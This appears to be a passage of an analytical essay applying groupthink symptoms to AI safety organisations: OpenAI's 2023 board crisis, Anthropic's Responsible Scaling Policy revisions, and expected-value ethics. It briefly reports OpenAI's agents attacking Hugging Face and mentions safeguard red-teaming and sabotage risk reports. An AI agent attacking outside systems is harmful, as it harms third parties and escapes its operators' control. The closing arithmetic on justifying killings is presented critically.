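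OpenAI was more than a year old when the grant was announced, so it would almost certainly have existed without the money, and few critics had claimed otherwise. They compared the real OpenAI with a poorer one, which might have had to accept worse terms from investors or run fewer experiments. One critic modeled research as drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. In this model, $30 million buys 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one success. For a lab that can already afford 100 draws, 30 more raise the chance from 63% to 73%. For a lab with a billion dollars, they add practically nothing. The defender thought this a poor model of how investors fund AI companies, since they pay for smaller milestones. The effect of the grant depends on how easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere in 2017, which can't be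 tested now.

The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. Another supporter, who considered this quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made, thought its main possible downside was that it implicitly recommended OpenAI and so led effective altruists to take jobs there. This supporter guessed that people with effective altruist motives had brought powerful AI closer by six months to three years, but also that most of them would have worked there without the grant and that their presence was probably good on balance. These are one person's guesses, but the main downside is roughly the one Hoffman had described in 2017.

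In the Patel interview, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he called the claim that OpenAI had been a negative force highly debatable, and he stressed that much of the point of the grant had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

Open Philanthropy's published reasoning for the 2017 grant discussed the possible benefits at length. It conceded that OpenAI might not be a positive force, but it did not discuss whether the grant itself might speed up a dangerous technology or lead people to trust OpenAI more than it had earned. Hoffman raised both concerns publicly within weeks. The failure to discuss these risks is the strongest sign of overconfidence in the decision.

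### From a charity to a company

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, and the organization created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Microsoft eventually invested about $13 billion. The nonprofit's board kept formal control, and some directors expected that to be enough to withstand pressure from investors. According to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) report on her testimony, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in November 2018, was "cautiously optimistic" at the time because she believed the organization's structure would help it resist that pressure.

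Karnofsky gave up his seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped start Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. Some observers suspect that Karnofsky recommended her, but that is conjecture. Open Philanthropy's published terms gave Karnofsky a seat but did not provide for a successor. One commenter later called the seat one of the safety community's most important assets and was surprised that nobody seemed to have fought to keep it.

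The directors who remained had trouble learning what the company was doing. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, and told the court that she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Shivon Zilis, also a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the entire board had expressed extreme concern about it. So the directors noticed the warnings but did little about them for a year.

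In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist in 2023, said that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he saw no chance of it until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Several directors then left, and by the autumn of 2023 the board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora.

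That October, Toner and her co-authors published a paper that included some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices and, as Sutskever remembered it, praise for Anthropic. Altman tried to have Toner removed from the board, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. Sutskever thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported asking her to leave. The dispute then turned against Altman. Field and Lopatto (2026), reporting from the courtroom, write that Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign. The other director denied saying anything like that.

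### The firing and return of Altman

According to Toner, the decision to fire Altman began with a conversation in which Sutskever told her about serious concerns. After further talks with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page he wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and played executives off against one another. Most of the supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a form that would disappear after they read it. His reason, quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, was that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

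On November 17, 2023, the four of them fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Fan and Nguyen quote the public explanation that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that the directors had reached this conclusion after "a deliberative review process". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's later testimony that there was no single cause, only a pattern that concerned Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he told the directors that, if this was their decision, it was "a terrible way to execute it". They answered that it was too late to stop.

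The company turned on the directors almost at once. McCauley recalled hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about an "evil coup". Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, tried to hire Altman and Brockman to keep them from starting a competitor. More than 90% of the staff threatened to quit. Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, also wanted Altman back. Sutskever changed sides and signed the staff's letter, saying he wanted to save the company. Within a week Altman was in charge again, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had lost their seats. A commentator in IMD's *OpenAI* saw "desperate amateurishness" in the affair.

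The day after the firing, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, with Dario Amodei as a possible chief executive. Sutskever testified that Anthropic's leaders were excited, that he himself was very unhappy, and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He said the talks were extremely brief and ended when Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner denied having arranged the call with Anthropic and said Sutskever was wrong that the other directors had supported a merger. At the trial she called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". A director can think an option worth considering without supporting it, so the two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. They agree that the board was discussing who might run OpenAI after it had already fired the chief executive.

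All of these witnesses had something at stake. Sutskever still held shares in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and attributed the firing to misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust. The court did not settle who was right. KTVU's *Live updates* records that on May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

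### The board's decision and Janis's defects

The clearest of Janis's decision defects in this case is the lack of contingency plans. The OpenAI directors had two obvious sources of resistance to plan for. Many employees held shares, some worth tens of millions of dollars, and had reason to fear the shares would lose value. Microsoft had invested billions and could offer jobs to anyone who left. Toner acknowledged at the trial that the board had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor or customer.

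The directors also had no successor who would stand by the decision. Murati had provided much of the evidence against Altman, but a few days after his removal she was working to bring him back because, as she testified, the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever said he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". For a year he had been thinking about removing Altman, but he had apparently never worked out how the staff would react.

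The directors gathered their information just as narrowly. They did not hear from Altman or Brockman before deciding, or pull either man's personnel file. Several of Sutskever's accusations came from Murati, who had heard some of them from other people. He did not check them with those people or with others named in the memo. When asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He suggested executives for the other directors to interview, but did not know whether anyone had followed up. By 2025 he regarded a secondhand report as "an invitation for further investigation".

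The four directors who fired Altman may also not have agreed on what they wanted to achieve, which Janis's later model counts as another defect. Sutskever recalled that when the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, his fellow director Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but for him the answer at that moment was "definitely" no.

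The evidence on options is thinner. The directors could have hired outside investigators first, as the new board did afterwards. Sutskever would presumably have answered that Altman would have heard of an investigation and stopped it. This fear explains much of the secrecy, which in turn explains why the directors consulted so few people. They guarded carefully against Altman but hardly prepared for the reaction to his firing.

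Groupthink is not needed to explain these faults. Sutskever called the process "rushed" when an OpenAI lawyer asked him about it, and he attributed the haste to the board's inexperience "in board matters". Four inexperienced people in a hurry could have made all of these mistakes even if each of them had privately doubted the plan.

### What became of the influence

The safety-minded directors lost much of their influence after the crisis. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team preparing for advanced AI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved her team and its superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. Zico Kolter, a safety researcher who joined the board that August, disagreed that OpenAI had abandoned safety. He told the jury that about 200 people at the company worked on it and that he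 had not seen the company put profit first.

Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that they had acted to save OpenAI's system of self-regulation. They said Altman's behavior had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and safety rules, and concluded that society could not rely on AI companies to govern themselves and that governments should step in. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after Altman's firing, rejected their account in the same magazine and pointed to the outside review they had commissioned. Toner has also called for independent auditors, so that companies don't grade "their own homework".

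Blaming the structure suited the two former directors, since the alternative was to blame their own preparation. Their argument still has some force, because even a well-prepared board would have faced employees and an investor with billions of dollars at stake in Altman's return. McCauley had joined hoping that the structure could withstand that kind of pressure, and she said publicly that it could not. Her admission is some evidence against an illusion of invulnerability, since people under one tend to explain a failure away and try the same thing again.

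### Overconfidence, haste or a long shot

The 2017 grant looks more like a knowing long-shot bet than an illusion of invulnerability. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was willing to invest a lot "for a relatively small chance of very large impact". It predicted disagreements with its partner, published embarrassing personal ties and named the questions by which it would judge the result. A group that felt invulnerable would have had little reason to write any of this. Open Philanthropy also left out some harms and seems never to have published its reviews. Both may be faults, but neither is evidence that its staff felt safe, and the missing reviews came after the decision. The symptom is **not shown** for the grant.

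The board's decision in 2023 is harder to classify. It contains the closest thing to Moyers's description, a quiet assumption that the other side would fold. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and seem to have assumed that this was enough to make the dismissal last. Sutskever's expectation about the staff is direct evidence that one of the four assumed this, and the lack of any preparation suggests that the others did too.

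But unlike Kennedy's advisers in Janis's study, who deferred to the president, the directors investigated and fired Altman, their most powerful member. They also largely lacked the cohesion that Janis's theory requires. Sutskever had not dealt with Toner or McCauley very often in 2023, and he had supported Toner's removal only weeks before he voted with her. If Sutskever remembered Toner's remark about the mission correctly, she was prepared to see the company fail, which would be unusual in someone who felt invulnerable.

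The remaining evidence is one event in one group, the board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023, which inexperience and haste could plausibly explain instead. It supports only a weak verdict of **partial**. The 2017 grant can't strengthen that verdict, because a different group made the grant six years earlier, and Karnofsky, the only person involved in both the grant and the board's work, had left the board two years before the firing.

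## Collective rationalization: the case for safety-minded labs building frontier AI

Collective rationalization is a group's habit of explaining away warnings about a decision it has already made. Any group that sticks to a decision has reasons for doing so, and a rationalization looks much like a good argument on paper. It is more revealing to check whether the group said beforehand what would make it change course, and whether it did so when that happened. A group may fairly revise its conditions when it learns something new, but a revision looks more like rationalization if the group already knew the reason for it when it set the conditions, or if it moves a limit just before reaching it.

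Anthropic is the best test case for collective rationalization in AI safety. Its founders believed that AI could cause a catastrophe and decided to build it themselves. People who share their fears have long told them that this is a mistake. The company has also published its argument for building AI, the conditions it set for doing so, and its changes to those conditions.

Seven of the people who left OpenAI over its attitude to safety founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the group also did not trust OpenAI's leaders with a technology as powerful as AI, and some added that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had clashed personally. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and it had a safety team before it had a product. By November 2026 it had more than 5,000 employees.

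The founders had acted on a warning about one lab before they started another. They then had to explain why one more company at the frontier would make people safer.

### The argument for a careful lab

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contains the company's fullest early explanation, which rests on four claims.

One argument for safety-minded labs building frontier AI is that powerful AI is probably coming soon, whoever builds it. Anthropic pointed out that the computation used for the largest models was growing tenfold each year, and that more computation improved models in predictable ways. Models had also overcome obstacles that looked serious in 2019, such as logical reasoning. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. It thought this picture was more likely than not to be right, but added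 that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development." The forecast of rapid progress has held up very well.

A forecast of fast progress does not show that nobody can slow it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replies that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. Anthropic's founders also helped make their own forecast come true. Several of them worked out the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size, and their team led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's breakthrough language model of 2020. Anthropic's defenders can answer that many companies and governments now have the means to build powerful AI, so the technology would arrive without Anthropic. That is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's absence would have prevented powerful AI, but its absence might still have delayed it, which matters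 a great deal to people who think safety research needs more time.

Anthropic also claimed that safety research needs frontier models because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. It expected that if future models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models could prove it. However, researchers can study a model without owning the company that trains it, and Anthropic now gives outside evaluators such access. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the testing group METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. But they have this access only because Anthropic grants it. Anthropic had also argued in 2023 that research was not enough and that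 somebody had to build the findings into products quickly.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This fits the claim that the worst dangers appear only in stronger models. But it also suggests that the frontier research of 2023 could teach little about those dangers, and that a lab following this logic would keep building until its models were dangerous enough to be worth studying.

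Another claim is that a careful lab improves the conduct of the others, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Firmer evidence comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023, which voluntarily links the capabilities of its models to safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic's lead, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these policies.

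In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's strategy pushes its competitors to race toward superintelligence as well as better safety, and that the standard it sets is "still woefully inadequate". He adds that, by Amodei's own account, the strategy also works for a company in second place. Amodei accepts this and agrees that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) sees competition as pushing every frontier company to spend too little on safety. There is real evidence that competitors imitate safety measures, but writing a safety policy costs a company far less than delaying a product, and nobody has shown that competitors copy the expensive ones.

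Finally, Anthropic claimed that it could stop. It wrote that in a pessimistic scenario, where nobody can make very advanced AI safe, its job would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. Amodei repeated in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

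Stopping becomes harder as a company grows. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, and that critics expect the listing to test its promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. Amodei responds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Whether it would use that freedom depends on its leaders, and their past decisions are the best evidence of what they would do.

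### The trade-off in numbers

The argument for a careful lab depends on how much safer its systems are and how much it speeds up everyone else. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the two effects compare.

Suppose the industry builds 100 AI systems, each with a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. A careful lab enters and builds 30 of the 100, each with half the risk of the other labs' systems. Its entry also intensifies the race, which raises the risk of the other labs' systems from 10% to 11%. The careful lab's systems then have a risk of 5.5%, and the average is 0.7 × 11% + 0.3 × 5.5% = 9.35%, so the lab has made the world slightly safer. If the race raises the risk of the other labs' systems to 12% instead, the average is 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 6% = 10.2%, and the world would have been safer without the lab.

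The break-even point is a usual risk of about 11.8%. Amodei and Mowshowitz are in effect arguing about the usual risk, which falls if competitors copy the careful lab's safeguards and rises if they cut corners to keep up. Either could be right about the net effect.

The result also depends on how careful the lab really is. If its systems are only 20% safer than the others, the break-even point drops to about 10.6%, so a small acceleration is enough to make its entry harmful. The result depends, too, on the lab's 30 systems replacing ones other companies would have built. If they are additional, the expected number of accidents rises from 7 to 8.5 even if nobody else changes anything.

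Nobody can measure these quantities, and a lab's founders probably think highly of their own carefulness. They could therefore reach a comfortable answer without being dishonest, by choosing a favorable guess each time. So it matters whether Anthropic tied its decisions to something outsiders could check.

### Staying behind the frontier

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude, its AI model, in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

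Holding back a finished product was a sacrifice for a young company. But in *Core views* Anthropic described a practice without promising to stay behind or setting a condition under which it would refuse to take the lead, so it had no such commitment to break later.

In September 2026 Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race, and two months later Amodei defended the advantages of being ahead. The company had earlier held back a model that might have advanced the public frontier. Now it argued that leading makes it a better influence, a position that suits a successful company better. Amodei did openly acknowledge the downside, which someone who was rationalizing would be tempted to leave out.

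### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic turned its claim that it could stop into rules. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were sets of increasingly strict safeguards. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not meet this requirement.

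The promise always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version widened the exception to cover cases where a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" and note that it was in a footnote. Many readers thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

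Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July edition, includes a log of most of the changes since 2023.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Safety levels, and a pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Wider exception for competitors; six months between full evaluations instead of three; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
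| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | More detailed thresholds; no more commitment to define the tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | No requirement to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No general promise to pause; separate lists of company plans and industry recommendations; regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
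| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised threshold for automated research; complete Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Several of these changes loosened a rule that Anthropic had found awkward. When it reviewed the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and left basic techniques out of some tests. In one area, its tests were not designed to show that a model was a safe distance below the threshold. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and disclosed them. It then doubled the interval between evaluations and replaced the fixed safety margin with a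 more general requirement.

Anthropic published its own lapses, which is a counterexample to collective rationalization, since a group that wanted to protect its confidence would keep quiet about them. Relaxing the rules afterwards is more ambiguous. Anthropic said the three-month schedule made its teams test often rather than thoroughly, which is plausible. A three-day lapse is also weak grounds for accusing the company of betraying its commitments.

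The first serious test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not be sure whether its models had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The science of evaluating them was too immature to settle the question. Anthropic put the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in place anyway, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. This is good evidence against collective rationalization, because a rationalizing group would have used the uncertainty as an excuse to wait.

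In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the security part of the ASL-3 standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that danger. The argument may be correct, but Anthropic made the requirement easier to meet just as it took effect.

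### Version 3.0

Anthropic revised another threshold in February 2026. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the promise to write an affirmative case and replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

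This is the strongest evidence of rationalization in the history of the policy. The company was approaching a limit, said so, and moved it. But when Anthropic launched its previous model, it had promised to report on the sabotage risk of every clearly more capable model, and it published the report on Opus 4.6 on the same day as its warning. In version 3.0 it went further and committed to Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally.

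The larger change was that Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It split the policy into plans it would carry out regardless of its competitors and recommendations for the whole industry. As of July 2026, an appendix commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will then wait until it can match them.

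Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is tied with a careless competitor, which is when commercial pressure would be strongest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but does not say which.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in its post introducing the new version. First, the thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials did not help much, because more powerful models had arrived by the time they finished. Second, governments had done little, and national politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by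 the research organization RAND that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

These reasons rested on a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

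Anthropic learned some of this only after 2023. It could not have known how ambiguous its tests would be, and it had hoped that governments would act once the dangers became visible. But in the same post it wrote that it had recognized from the start that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. The original exception shows that the problem of careless competitors was also foreseeable. If a group gives up a promise for a reason it knew when it made the promise, either it has learned that the reason matters more than it thought, or it never meant the promise to bind in hard cases.

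### Defenders and critics of the change

Holden Karnofsky, who once represented Open Philanthropy on OpenAI's board, led Anthropic's work on version 3.0. In a blog post that Williams and Freund summarize, he wrote that the biggest change in the new policy was its move away from an implied promise to pause unilaterally. He stressed how much effort the existing protections had taken and did not expect sufficient regulation.

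Anthropic's side also argued that the old policy had created a bad incentive. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. This is an unusually frank description of how a lab might come to rationalize. Anthropic responded by removing the penalty for admitting the risk. That should make its Risk Reports more honest, but it also means that admitting the risk no longer obliges the company to do anything in particular.

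Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favorably. They compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would make it fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks, which they thought was the best option. They agreed that the collective-action problem is real and pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard.

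They still worried that a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect as a pause, which would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They added that if Anthropic really believed only collective action could solve the problem, it should have been pushing harder for regulation, and that its reports would still depend largely on its own judgment of itself.

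Sympathetic specialists were relaxed partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they did not believe the promise, Anthropic gave up less by withdrawing it than critics suppose. But it had also received more credit for the promise than it deserved from those who did believe it.

The Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it the day before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The statement accused the company of racing to build what it warns about and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in AI safety.

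Critics fairly accuse Anthropic of weakening its promise to pause and its planned security standards. "Quietly" is a poor description of version 3.0, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation and a list of what had failed. The word better fits the wider exception of 2024, which was in a footnote. The critics' best point may be that Anthropic let people think its promise was firmer than it was, a point Williams and Freund also report.

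### What Anthropic did next

Later versions of the policy strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its oversight trust more power over outside reviews. In July it reduced the number of employees entitled to see complete Risk Reports, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. It also revised its threshold for automated research again. Anthropic will consider the new threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Steady progress would not meet the speed condition, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

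In his September essay comparing the models of 2023 to bacteria, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The threshold is supposed to detect this development. Because "drastically" is not a measurement, the remark does not prove that the pace had doubled, but it shows how hard it will be to tell when the condition has been met.

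The same essay contains some of the best evidence against rationalization. In 2023 Amodei had thought a pause made little sense, but he now called for slowing down. The other reason he changed his mind was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that it would be easy to dismiss the incident as harmless or as another company's failure, but that every frontier lab should act as if the incident had happened there. A group that rationalizes dismisses such warnings, particularly when they concern a rival. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, which it has since done.

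Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, did not think caution inside the labs was enough. In an open letter of October 8, he urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (Bengio, 2026). He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and to those who had trained on his work. For a long time, he wrote, he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He called this "motivated reasoning," or "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue.

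Bengio's confession shows that an eminent scientist can rationalize for years without any pressure from a close group. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's staff, many of whom joined because they were worried about AI. Some of them can also answer his advice with a version of the company's own argument, that the lab would be worse without them.

Suppose again that the usual risk is 12% and the careful lab's is 6%, so that the industry average is 10.2%. If the safety staff leave and the lab becomes as risky as the others, the average rises to 12%. Their departure reduces the risk overall only if it slows the race or persuades governments to act, and so brings the average below 10.2%. Bengio's advice would therefore be good if many people left together and drew attention to the danger, but probably bad for one engineer with real influence over safety whose departure went unnoticed.

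On November 30, eleven days after the company listed its shares, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees from model development to safety and security work. Johnson instead reports delays to the public release of new models and to their full use by Anthropic's own staff. The two accounts are compatible because Amodei described several measures. He called the decision a precaution, not a response to an incident, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

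The delay shows that Anthropic will slow down even when its own policy does not require it to. Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The delay has done the company little harm so far, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Amodei still opposes a full pause as unworkable and undesirable, and according to Johnson he indicated that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors overtook it.

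Anthropic has also met some of the goals it set in place of its old promises. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a February goal to build an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outside hackers it pays to do so. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic finished in October. But the Roadmap goals are not binding, and none of them specifies when Anthropic must stop.

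### Rationalization or a hard problem

If rationalization occurred, it was among the leaders who set Anthropic's policy and not across the wider AI safety community, which includes some of the company's fiercest critics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

Two events fit the symptom. Anthropic narrowed a security standard in the month it took effect. In February 2026, two weeks after admitting that it might soon reach its threshold for automated research, it raised the threshold and withdrew its promise to pause in the same policy rewrite. In both cases, the company gave itself more room to continue with a decision it had already made.

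The symptom is **partial**, because the evidence against it is about as strong as the evidence for it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it could have cited uncertainty as a reason not to. It published its own lapses and an account of what had gone wrong with its policy, and its chief executive changed his mind about slowing down after a competitor's accident. The changes also have other possible explanations. The collective-action problem is serious enough to have persuaded two outside analysts who began as skeptics, and commercial interest could explain the same decisions even if the leaders had no wish for harmony. Published documents do not show what objections, if any, people raised before the company adopted the changes.

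Amodei's January deadline will add a little evidence. "Not satisfied" is a loose condition, and Anthropic will judge for itself whether the condition has been met. But the outside evaluators now working inside the company will be able to compare that judgment with what they have seen.

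## Belief in the group's own morality: ends and means

The third symptom is belief in the group's inherent morality. Nobody asks whether a plan is wrong, because everyone assumes that people like them would not choose a wicked one. This differs from holding strong moral views, since someone who thinks that preventing human extinction matters more than anything else may still agonize over whether a particular way of preventing it is wrong.

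The evidence usually lies in what members leave unsaid, but Janis also described a group that did consider the harm to civilians. In 1966 President Johnson's advisers chose bombing targets in North Vietnam at their regular Tuesday lunches. They weighed the military advantage, the risk to American aircraft and pilots, the danger of drawing other countries into the war and the danger of heavy civilian casualties, and averaged the four as a teacher averages marks. Janis admitted that the evidence was scant, but he suspected that this routine let the advisers feel morally justified because they had taken civilians into account.

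Many people in AI safety also put numbers on moral questions. Their critics think that the numbers can excuse almost anything.

### The arithmetic of the whole future

The expected value of a plan is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* objects that once the goal is to save humanity and its distant descendants, this sum seems to justify any sacrifice in the present. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2003 that each second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses 100 trillion potential lives.

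Suppose a plan would kill a million people and lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If the future could contain 10 quadrillion lives, the plan would save 10 billion lives on average, or 10,000 for every person it kills. Bostrom estimates that even more potential lives than that are lost with every two minutes of delay in colonizing space. Someone who counted only one in a hundred of the 10 quadrillion lives would still conclude that the plan saves 100 people for each one it kills. By the same reasoning, lying or stealing to prevent extinction would seem easy to justify.

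But the plan might instead raise the chance of extinction by one in a million. If it has a 51% chance of working and a 49% chance of backfiring, the expected gain falls to 200 million lives, still far more than the million deaths. If the chance of working is 49.9%, the expected result is a loss of 20 million future lives, on top of the people the plan kills. The plan breaks even at 50.005%. Nobody can estimate the chance that a mass killing will help the far future to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, and the person making the estimate is usually the one who wants to go ahead.

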